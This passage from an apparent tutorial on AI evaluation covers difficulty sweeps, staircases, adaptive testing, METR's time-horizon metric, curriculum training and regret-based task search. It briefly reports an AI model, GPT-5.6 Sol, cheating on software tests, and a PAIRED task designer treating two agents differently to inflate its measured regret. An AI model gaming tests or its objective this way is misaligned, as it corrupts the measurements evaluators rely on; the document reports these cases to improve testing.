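As with the Time puzzle, a level that mixes instance types can reach its target rate without containing any moderately hard instances. Choi and colleagues retuned the Korean cipher for Qwen3.5-27B by mixing in easier instances that only reverse the text. These made up 80% of instances at Easy, 54% at Medium and 27% at Hard, and the model's success rates were 75%, 53% and 25%. All three rates are inside their bands, but they mostly reflect the share of easier instances.

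## Finding the edge of a system's ability

Difficulty levels tuned on one model can be far from the edge of another system's ability, so each new system needs its own search. A tester can run the system at a fixed set of difficulty levels and fit a curve to the results, move up or down a level after every few attempts, or calculate which test instance would be most informative to run next.

### A fixed sweep and a fitted curve

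In a sweep, the tester chooses the settings in advance and runs the same number of instances at each. Suppose an agent attempts 40 delivery instances at each of five sizes, always with 4 constraints and 20 irrelevant records (all results illustrative):

| Deliveries | Passed, out of 40 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 88% | 86% |
| 10 | 27 | 68% | 71% |
| 16 | 21 | 53% | 50% |
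| 22 | 11 | 28% | 29% |
| 28 | 6 | 15% | 14% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, which has the same S shape as the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (m − n)))

Here n is the number of deliveries, m is the number at which the agent succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness. A program looks for the values of m and k that make the observed results most probable. It calculates this probability for each candidate pair by multiplying together the predicted chance of success for every attempt that passed and the predicted chance of failure for every attempt that failed. The best pair is m = 16 and k = 0.15.

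The same curve gives the size at which the agent reaches any other success rate p:

n = m − ln(p / (1 − p)) / k

For 80%, this is 16 − 1.39/0.15, or about 7 deliveries, and for 20% it is about 25. This agent's edge is therefore wide, which a single number such as 16 would not show.

All 200 attempts help estimate the midpoint, which has a 95% range of about 14 to 18 deliveries. Using only the 40 attempts at 16 deliveries would make that range about twice as wide, even if the tester already knew the slope.

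A sweep needs settings on both sides of the midpoint. A curve fitted to only the first two rows of the table would put the midpoint at about 14 deliveries, and three more passes at 10 deliveries would move that estimate to 18. The tester should also compare the curve with the measured rates, because a logistic curve always falls smoothly, even when the real results level off or reverse.

Sweeps work well for a new generator, whose difficulty levels may be in the wrong order, and for comparing systems, since they can all attempt the same instances. The attempts can also run in parallel. But a sweep wastes some attempts on settings far from the edge, where the result is nearly certain in advance.

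### Staircases

In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to sensations, researchers often need to find the faintest tone a listener can detect. They use a staircase, in which each response helps determine the level of the next tone. One common rule, which Harry Levitt analysed in 1971, makes the task harder after two successes in a row and easier after one failure.

If the success rate at a level is p, the chance of two successes in a row is p². The level therefore rises with probability p² and falls with probability 1 − p². The two balance when p² = 0.5, so the staircase settles around the level where the success rate is 70.7%.

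This invented run starts at 6 deliveries and moves in steps of 2:

| Attempts | Deliveries | Results | Next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | pass, pass | 8 |
| 3–4 | 8 | pass, pass | 10 |
| 5–6 | 10 | pass, pass | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | fail | 10 |
| 8–9 | 10 | pass, fail | 8 |
| 10–11 | 8 | pass, pass | 10 |
| 12–13 | 10 | pass, pass | 12 |
| 14–15 | 12 | pass, fail | 10 |
| 16 | 10 | fail | 8 |
| 17–18 | 8 | pass, pass | 10 |

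The run changes direction at 12, 8, 12 and 8 deliveries. These turning points average 10, where the curve fitted to the sweep predicts 71% success. A real run of 18 attempts would rarely match the curve this closely.

Raising the level after every success and lowering it after every failure settles at the level where the system succeeds 50% of the time. Requiring three successes in a row before raising the level settles where it succeeds 79.4% of the time. A tester who starts far below the edge of the system's ability can use fewer attempts by doubling the number of deliveries until the first failure and then using small steps.

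A staircase doesn't require fitted difficulties, but its levels must be in the right order. On NOLLI's Kinship puzzle, where Claude Opus 4.8 did better at Hard than at Easy, moving down a level after a failure would have given the model a harder task. A staircase must also run attempts one at a time. If each delivery attempt takes an hour, 18 attempts take 18 hours, while a parallel sweep of 200 could finish in one hour. Staircases therefore suit short tasks with one reliable difficulty parameter, when the tester needs only the rough location of the edge and not the slope.

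### How much each attempt reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely a result can locate a system's ability. For a pass-or-fail result, it is the square of how fast the success rate changes with ability, divided by the variance of the result. Under the Rasch model, both the rate of change and the variance equal p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). Adding it up over all attempts gives the standard error of the ability estimate:

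standard error = 1 / √(total information)

To reach a standard error of 0.2, a test needs a total of 25:

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 70.7% | 0.207 | 121 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 278 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2,525 |

When a system succeeds on 90% of tasks, the tester needs about 2.8 times as many attempts to measure its ability with the same precision as when it succeeds on 50%. The same is true at 10%, because the tester learns as little from an expected failure as from an expected success. A staircase procedure that targets 70.7% success needs only about a fifth more attempts than testing at 50%.

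The same calculation shows that the staircase run's estimate of 10 deliveries is rough. Its 18 attempts provide about 3.5 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.53 in difficulty. Each delivery adds 0.15 to the difficulty on the fitted curve, so the standard error is about 3.6 deliveries, and the 95% range is roughly 3 to 17 deliveries.

In the two-parameter model, the information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the discrimination. A well-matched question with a discrimination of 2 provides 1 unit, so 25 of them provide as much information as 100 well-matched Rasch questions. Guessing raises the success rate at which a question is most informative, from 50% to about 68% if the system can guess correctly a quarter of the time.

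### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test estimates the system's ability after each result, then chooses the instance that gives the most information at that estimate. Unlike a staircase, it uses every earlier result and can change several parameters at once. Suppose the estimate for a delivery agent is 1.4. With 20 irrelevant records, the equation fitted earlier gives a difficulty of 1.4 for both 12 deliveries with 4 constraints and 10 deliveries with 5 constraints. Either setting would be a good next choice.

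In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six existing benchmarks. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, using the results of 102 language models from a public leaderboard. Their program then chose questions one at a time, up to a fixed number. They tested it on versions of six other language models saved at different points in training, during which ability changes greatly. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions were very easy at the start and very hard at the end.

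Hofmann and colleagues judged the scores partly by how well they predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. On MMLU, their method predicted rank better than random selection with a fiftieth as many questions, and the scores fluctuated less from one saved version of a model to the next. Its advantage over methods more careful than random selection depended on the number of questions. With 10 questions per benchmark, the average error in predicted rank was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for one of these methods. With 143 questions, the error was 8.6 places, compared with 8.7 for another, although the scores still fluctuated less than a third as much.

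The researchers found that one part of the method, scoring by fitted ability, improved the predictions, while the other, choosing questions adaptively, reduced the fluctuation. A tester who can't run attempts one by one could therefore still benefit from fitted scores on a fixed set of instances.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe ATLAS in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. ATLAS stops a test when the standard error is small enough instead of after a fixed number of questions. It uses results from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks, using 90% of the models to fit the questions and 10% to test the method. Each test starts by assuming that the model has average ability. After the first question, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative questions remaining, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on one type. It asks between 30 and 500 questions.

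On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, ATLAS used 41 of about 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from the full-set estimates by 0.157 on average, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3. Across the five benchmarks, it used 30 to 89 questions. A test that reached the 500-question limit would still be about 90% shorter than the full HellaSwag set.

These savings leave out the work of producing the original results, which both methods took from a leaderboard. The delivery test has no leaderboard, so its designer would have to run many agents on it before adaptive testing could save any work. The small error on HellaSwag shows only that a short test can reproduce the score from a long one, so if the long test measures familiarity with the material, the short one will too.

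ATLAS also discards questions that more than 95% of models answer correctly. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it removes the difficulty level that every competent system should pass. A tester should run that level separately, since an adaptive test would score failures caused by a broken harness as low ability.

### What a small calibration sample does

Adaptive testing treats the fitted question difficulties as known, but they are estimates too. Under the Rasch model, if N AI models each attempt a question once, the standard error of its difficulty is at best 2/√N. That is 0.4 for 25 models, 0.2 for 100 and 0.06 for 1,000. The real error is larger because many models will find the question far too easy or too hard.

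Running the same models again only partly solves the problem. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that repeated queries can reduce the noise in a model's results but don't add independent test-takers. Five delivery agents with 1,000 attempts each at a setting would give precise success rates for those five, but the rates might still be of little use for predicting how a sixth would do. In the cipher puzzle, for example, the step from Easy to Medium was much larger for one model than for another. Adding closely related models has the same problem, because they tend to fail on the same questions.

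Adaptive selection can make the errors worse. Information grows with the square of discrimination, so the program tends to pick questions with high estimated discrimination, including some whose estimates are high only by luck. Suppose 25 well-matched questions have an estimated discrimination of 2 but a true discrimination of 1. The calculated standard error would be 0.2 when the real one was 0.4, so the test would stop too early.

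The fitted values might not hold for newer and stronger models. Li and colleagues checked this by holding out whole model families and by testing newer models, and report that the values transferred reasonably well. When a model has mastered every question in a fixed set, a generator can still produce harder ones at a new setting, but its designer then has to estimate that setting's difficulty from the fitted equation or from further runs.

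Adaptive testing suits an established test that many systems will take. Each system gets different instances, so comparisons between systems depend on the fitted difficulties being accurate. A fixed sweep is easier to check because its raw success rates can be compared directly.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tests them across a fixed range of difficulty, measured by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

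The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program fits this curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 1 hour to 2 adds as much difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20. According to METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, the set has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The fit gives each task in a large family less weight, so one kind of task doesn't dominate.

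On the original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two numbers determine the slope. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so:

β = ln 4 / ln(289 minutes / 27 minutes) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.585, or about two-thirds. The odds are even at the 50% horizon, so they are 2 to 3 at twice that length (about 9 hours 38 minutes). The curve therefore predicts about 40% success on tasks that long, which means the horizon is not a limit beyond which the model always fails.

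The edge is also very wide. The same curve would not fall to 20% until task length reached about 52 hours, well beyond the longest tasks in the set, so METR could observe the upper half of the curve much better than the lower half.

Part of this width comes from differences between tasks that take people the same time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at some length therefore doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length.

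### Objections to human time as a scale

Measuring difficulty by human time, as METR does, works for very different tasks, and readers can understand the measure without knowing the tasks. METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also reports that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. The post suggests that this is because agents struggle more with long chains of actions than with the individual steps.

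Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is very small and biased, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. METR replies that the people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. It accepts that they know less about the surrounding project than an employee would, and so probably take longer. A 2-hour task is therefore closer to two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer than for someone who knows the code.

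The human times are noisy. In its March analysis, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest measured times are the most likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data are often partly due to luck. This would make the best models' 50% horizons too long by perhaps 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no effect to 60%. Using only successful attempts may also distort the times, since the people who fail may be those who would have taken longest.

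METR largely agrees with its critics about realism. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and under more holistic scoring. It also expects horizons to vary by orders of magnitude across different kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models can only handle much shorter tasks in real research than such charts imply. Because he compares different sets of tasks, his argument is evidence against applying METR's estimates to less clearly defined work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

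Some objections concern how readers interpret the horizon. One of the method's main developers writes in METR's January 2026 post on its limitations that the horizon measures the amount of human work an AI can replace, not how long the AI can work independently. The AI often finishes the work much faster than a person would.

METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The same distinction applies to the delivery test. If 100 orders split into ten independent districts, the agent faces ten small scheduling problems. Constraints that connect the districts, such as a shared van, would turn them into one large problem.

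The 80% horizon is more disputed than the 50% one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits the results with a model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and concludes that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high. But when METR tried alternative curves, recent models' 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. The estimate depends on what the 80% refers to and on the shape of the curve where there are few failures, so the 80% horizon is a poor basis for precise claims.

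### When the scale runs out

An estimate near the end of a scale depends on fewer tasks and more assumptions. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours long, the range that decided the ranking of leading models in 2025. In January 2026, METR released a revised set, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14. But in its progress report for February 2026, METR already described the new set as nearly saturated.

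After correcting its curve fitting in March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours and explains that METR needs tasks the model can't solve to put an upper limit on its ability. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available.

METR's March analysis shows how sensitive the estimate had become to occasional failures on very short tasks. Opus 4.6's failures on these tasks made the fitted curve shallower and lengthened the 50% horizon. When METR replaced all failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the curve became steeper. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record had improved, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

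Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Using different curve shapes changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. When METR used each curve to predict results on task families left out of the fit, the best version gave all models the same slope. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information, and it may do the same for a delivery agent with few results near the edge of its ability.

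Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure in May 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. By the formula used earlier, passing all five would show with 95% confidence only that a model's true success rate is above 55% (0.05^(1/5)). Repeated attempts at the same five tasks would add little evidence. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

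METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's next major model, gave no single usable horizon because the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR has since tried other measurements. In July it introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The scale has no built-in maximum, but its human side depends on an uncertain estimate that each 1% speedup costs people about $2,500. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five difficult tasks, including a version of the same speedup problem.

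METR extended the time scale in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Longer tasks extend the range, but their estimated times bring back the problem of noise, and open-ended tasks need human judgment instead of an automatic verifier.

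A generator can extend its scale with much less work than METR can, because no expert has to spend days on each new task. The tester should add harder settings before any system passes most instances at the current top level. If a system reaches that point first, the tester should report a lower bound, such as "at least 28 deliveries", rather than a point on a curve that no failures constrain.

### Training at a moving edge

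Reinforcement learning also works best on tasks near the edge of a model's ability, because a model that always succeeds or always fails at a task gets no signal about which attempts were better. Several training systems therefore adjust the difficulty as the model improves.

RLVE uses a one-way staircase. Each task family starts at level 0, and the program tracks the model's accuracy at the highest level in use. After a minimum number of attempts, it adds the next level if accuracy is at least 90%. It then resets the count either way. New problems come from a limited window of levels, so the easiest ones drop out as harder ones arrive. Zeng and colleagues compared this with fixed ranges of difficulty, which either became too easy or made learning inefficient.

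The level reached in RLVE is a poor measure of ability because the rule never lowers it. For example, if each check used 20 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 80% would have a 21% chance of reaching the 90% needed to move up in any one check, and a 68% chance of doing so at least once in five checks. Moving up by luck does little harm in training, where the window still includes lower levels, but it would inflate a test score.

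The SCALER method, which Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *SCALER*, moves the difficulty in both directions:

new difficulty = old difficulty + β × (accuracy − target)

For example, if β is 2 and the target is 50%, an accuracy of 80% raises the difficulty by 0.6, and an accuracy of 30% lowers it by 0.4. The program keeps the result between 0 and the highest level available. It handles fractional difficulties by mixing levels, so ten problems at difficulty 2.3 would include seven at level 2 and three at level 3. SCALER also replaces a task family when its difficulty has stopped rising over the last ten steps, or after five steps if the model has failed every problem or stayed at the top level throughout. The retired family can return later, when the model may be able to make progress on it.

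In Guo, Yang and colleagues' *GenEnv* (2025), a second language model writes the tasks. It receives this reward, where p is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of tasks:

reward = exp(−β × (p − 0.5)²)

The reward is highest when the agent's success rate, p, is 50%. Guo and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the strength of the agent's learning signal is proportional to p(1 − p), which is also the Fisher information in the Rasch model. Tasks whose outcomes are hardest to predict are therefore the most useful for both measuring and training an agent.

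However, a success rate near 50% doesn't guarantee a good task. If the task-writing model produced a question with two equally defensible answers and the verifier accepted only one, the agent might pass half the time. The task-writing model would then get the full reward for a task that teaches the agent nothing.

### Freezing the levels for evaluation

Success rates barely measure ability when a test follows the edge of what each agent can do. If the program keeps adjusting the difficulty until every agent passes 50% of instances, a weak agent and a strong one get about the same score. They differ only in the difficulty level they reach, perhaps 9 deliveries for the weak agent and 16 for the strong one. Comparing these levels is valid only if a given level means the same thing for both agents and stays the same over time.

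Zeng and colleagues train each model on problems that adapt to it, but they compare models on a fixed set of 2,500 problems, 50 from each of 50 task families that they left out of training. An adaptive test such as ATLAS can give each model different questions because each question's difficulty is fixed before the test begins.

Freezing a generator's levels means keeping the parameter values, generator code, verifier and step limits unchanged. The instances can still be new each time. If the tester fixes a bug or adds a harder level, they should assign a new version number and should not combine results from the two versions in one ranking without further checks.

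METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 changed even though the model did not. It was 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised set, then fell to about 4.9 hours when METR corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals, but a newer model measured only on the revised set would have had a slight advantage over an older one measured only on the original.

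Testers can correct for such changes by running some of the same systems on both versions. METR did this for 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the original tasks. Suppose five agents take both versions of the delivery test, and each agent's estimated ability is about 0.4 lower on the new one. The tester can then add 0.4 to new results before comparing them with old ones. If the difference is instead 0.1 for one agent and 0.9 for another, no single correction will work, because the change has affected some skills more than others.

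## Testing at and beyond the edge

A stress test is one whose difficulty is at or beyond the edge of a system's ability. Testers run stress tests to find an upper limit on what a system can do or to see how it fails, and the two aims need different levels of difficulty.

To set an upper limit, the tester picks a level that matters in practice and runs many attempts there, even if nearly all of them will fail. Suppose a company's busiest day has 40 deliveries. The curve fitted to the earlier sweep, with a midpoint of 16 deliveries and a steepness of 0.15, predicts a 2.7% success rate at 40 (all values illustrative). But the sweep stopped at 28 deliveries, so the tester has to test 40 directly. The agent should also get the best harness and largest budget the tester can provide, because a limit measured under poor conditions may not hold under better ones.

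To study failures, the tester needs levels inside the edge. At 16 deliveries, 100 attempts would give about 50 successes and 50 failures, and comparing them could show where the failed attempts go wrong. At 40 deliveries, there would be only about three successes, and most of the failures might come from the same early mistake, which would hide any later ones. A tester studying failures should use the harness that the agent will have in practice.

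Reading individual attempts can explain a low score. JafariRaviz and colleagues did this for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that committed too early in both TreeSearch and HillSearch. In TreeSearch, it often tried several branches, but once it chose one, it followed that branch to the end even when the rewards were poor. In HillSearch, where a model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve, it often spent most of its queries around the first peak it found. A designer could investigate this further by changing the generator parameter that sets how long the misleading rewards last.

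### Reading zero successes

The calculation used earlier for an unbroken run of successes also works for n independent failures. It gives the highest success rate that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, 3/n is a good approximation. The last column of this table gives the chance of at least one success in 20 further attempts if the true rate is at the upper bound:

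| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 20 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

Thirty failures in a row are weak evidence that a system can't do a task. One success in 100 attempts, rather than none, raises the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate only from 3.0% to 4.7%. But if the verifier is sound, that success proves that the system can sometimes do the task.

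### How many tries count

A system that succeeds on 3% of attempts has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.97^20). Which number matters depends on how people will use the system. If a dispatcher can check each schedule before sending out the vans, one valid schedule in 20 is enough. If the agent books the vans itself, only the first attempt counts. When every attempt has to succeed, repetition lowers the chance of success, so an agent that schedules 95% of days correctly has only a 36% chance of getting 20 days in a row right.

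These calculations assume the attempts are independent, which is often false for repeated attempts at the same instance. An average success rate of 3% could mean that the agent has a 3% chance on every instance, or that it always solves 3% of instances and never solves the rest. Twenty tries at one randomly chosen instance would succeed at least once 46% of the time in the first case and 3% of the time in the second. To tell these cases apart, the tester can run many instances several times each and check whether the successes cluster on a few of them.

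As in calibration, repeated tries at one instance may add no evidence. If an agent either always or never solves a given instance, ten failed tries at each of three instances give no more evidence than one failed try at each, and the agent could still solve up to 63% of instances (at 95% confidence). A shared fault, such as a misleading line in the prompt, can also make attempts at different instances fail together. A report should therefore give the number of different instances, the number of tries at each, and the rule for counting a success.

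### Searching for tasks that are hard but possible

A tester can choose hard settings by hand, but a program can search many more combinations of parameters. Random search is inefficient because, as Dsouza and colleagues point out, many random settings are trivial or unsolvable. A program that searches for the lowest success rate has a worse problem, because impossible tasks have a success rate of zero.

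In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one program to design mazes that would minimise another program's reward. The first program produced mazes with unreachable goals. In the delivery test, a similar search might choose a limit of 15 steps for 8 orders that need at least 16. The hidden schedule would be valid, but no agent could enter it in time. A solver check therefore has to enforce the step limit as well as the constraints.

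Dennis and colleagues choose tasks by highest regret instead of lowest reward. Regret is the best possible return on a task minus the agent's own return, where return is the total reward from an attempt. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) notes that an unsolvable task has a maximum regret of 0, since even the best possible agent would fail it. A search for high regret therefore does not favor impossible tasks.

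The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together: a designer, the agent they want to improve (the protagonist) and the second agent (the antagonist). Each round has these steps:

1. The designer builds a task.
2. Both agents attempt the same task several times.
3. A program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
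4. Training pushes the designer and the antagonist towards higher regret, and the protagonist towards lower regret.

In a stress test, the protagonist would be the system under test and would not change. Suppose it and a reference agent each make five attempts at four delivery settings, with a return of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure (all values illustrative):

| Setting | Reference agent's best return | Tested agent's average return | Regret |
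|---|---|---|---|
| 4 deliveries | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 20 deliveries | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 8 deliveries with contradictory constraints | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 deliveries, some after midnight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The search would choose the setting with 20 deliveries and correctly skip the impossible one. It would also skip the setting with deliveries after midnight, which is possible but which both agents fail because they mishandle the change of date. The estimated regret for that setting is 0, although the true regret is 1.

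The reward rule also affects which tasks the search selects. If agents earn more for finishing quickly, regret is highest on the easiest task that the tested agent fails and the reference agent solves. For example, if success earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01, a success in 20 steps returns 0.8 and one in 50 steps returns 0.5, so the designer gets more credit for the shorter task. This helps find tasks just beyond the edge, but a tester who wants the hardest solvable tasks should leave out the speed bonus.

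### Evidence that regret finds useful tasks

During training with PAIRED, the mazes became longer but remained solvable. The trained agents then attempted two difficult mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at one and 18% at the other, compared with 10% and 0% for agents trained against a designer that minimised their reward. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither. The results come from 50 attempts per maze, spread over only five training runs. They measure how useful the tasks are for training, not for testing.

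*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies regret to a finished agent, which is closer to a stress test. It describes MADRID, a method that searches a simulated football game for situations where the agent TiZero does worse than it could. TiZero was stronger than all the reference agents in random situations. But in about 90% of the situations MADRID found, a nominally weaker reference agent did better, so those situations were clearly not impossible. Random testing would have given little sign of this weakness.

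### When the regret estimate fails

Even a temporary weakness shared by both agents can make the estimate useless. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) used PAIRED to design websites where agents had to log in, book flights and complete similar tasks. Early in training, both agents did about equally badly, so the regret was close to 0 and the designer had little to learn from. Agents trained with the original PAIRED method failed to learn these tasks.

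Their first change was to treat whichever agent did better as the antagonist:

regret = max(A, P) − (A + P) / 2

Here A and P are the two agents' returns. The formula equals half the absolute difference between them, so it can't be negative, but it is still 0 when both fail equally. It would also work poorly for a stress test, because a setting that only the tested agent passes would score as high as one that only the reference agent passes.

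Their second change gives the designer a signal even when the agents do equally badly. It rewards the designer for adding fewer elements to a website while the better agent fails and more once it succeeds. This improved results for both versions of the regret formula. A delivery search could do the same by removing orders and constraints until the reference agent succeeds, then adding them back gradually. That would keep the search from getting stuck among settings where every agent fails, although it might still miss a weakness that both agents share. Using reference agents from different developers, or a solver with a different method, would make a shared weakness less likely.

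The estimate can also fail if the designer treats the two agents differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Dennis and colleagues tried to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the designer could change the forces on the robot's joints during a run. The designer appeared to tell the agents apart, and applied stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. The measured regret rose, but it no longer showed that a single task was both hard and possible. The researchers did not establish how the designer told the agents apart. A delivery generator can avoid the problem by fixing the whole instance before either agent starts.

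### Choosing tasks by p(1 − p)

A simpler rule needs no second agent. The tester runs the system several times on each candidate task and keeps the tasks with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the measured success rate. This quantity is the Fisher information from the Rasch model. It is highest at a success rate of 50% and falls to 0 when the system always succeeds or always fails.

The two rules are closely related. Suppose the second agent is a copy of the first and makes two independent attempts at a pass-or-fail task, each with probability p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Subtracting the first agent's average return, p, leaves p(1 − p). PAIRED's estimate can therefore be positive even when the agents are equally able, because it compares one agent's best attempt with the other's average.

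Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call p(1 − p) "learnability". Their method tests an agent on thousands of random tasks, keeps the most learnable, and trains the agent on a mixture of those and new random tasks. They compared this method with others that estimate regret from the agent's own reward predictions instead of from a second agent. On 2,500 robot-navigation maps, one of these estimates showed no correlation with learnability, and the other was so noisy that it often favoured maps the agent had already mastered. Training on learnable tasks gave better results in the hardest situations.

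However, p(1 − p) can't identify solvable tasks that a system never solves, because it gives them the same score as tasks the system always solves. It is also unreliable when successes are rare. A system with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, which would give the task a score of 0. The rule is therefore better for studying failures inside the edge than for finding an upper limit.

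Rutherford and colleagues also tested a third rule, which chose tasks by their failure rate, 1 − p. It did about as well as learnability when they used only solvable maps, because failure rate then closely matches regret. When they allowed unsolvable maps, the rule performed poorly because it favoured those maps. A generator that guarantees solvability can therefore search for the lowest success rate without a second agent.

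A search that keeps the worst results will include some that are bad only by chance, the same selection bias that affected BeTaL. To correct for this, Rutherford and colleagues run an agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable maps, select the worst few per cent, then run it again on those maps and report only the second set of results. If an agent had a true success rate of 80% on every map, the worst 1% would average about 43% in the first set of runs through chance alone, but about 80% in the second. In their experiments, agents trained by different methods had similar average success over all the maps but differed on their worst ones.

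### How the harness moves the edge

Each of these searches finds the edge of a model and its harness together. In September 2026, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores measure efficiency, not the share of games solved.

The Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface. A model can carry notes forward through a game, but it has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. These are the scores and total costs at each level of reasoning effort:

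| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The Standard score shows how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score shows what Astra can do with the memory features designed for it, so it is the better guide to the upper limit of Astra's ability. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

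With better memory handling, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, the tripling mentioned earlier, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness had also discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Many of the original failures therefore showed the limits of the model without its memory.

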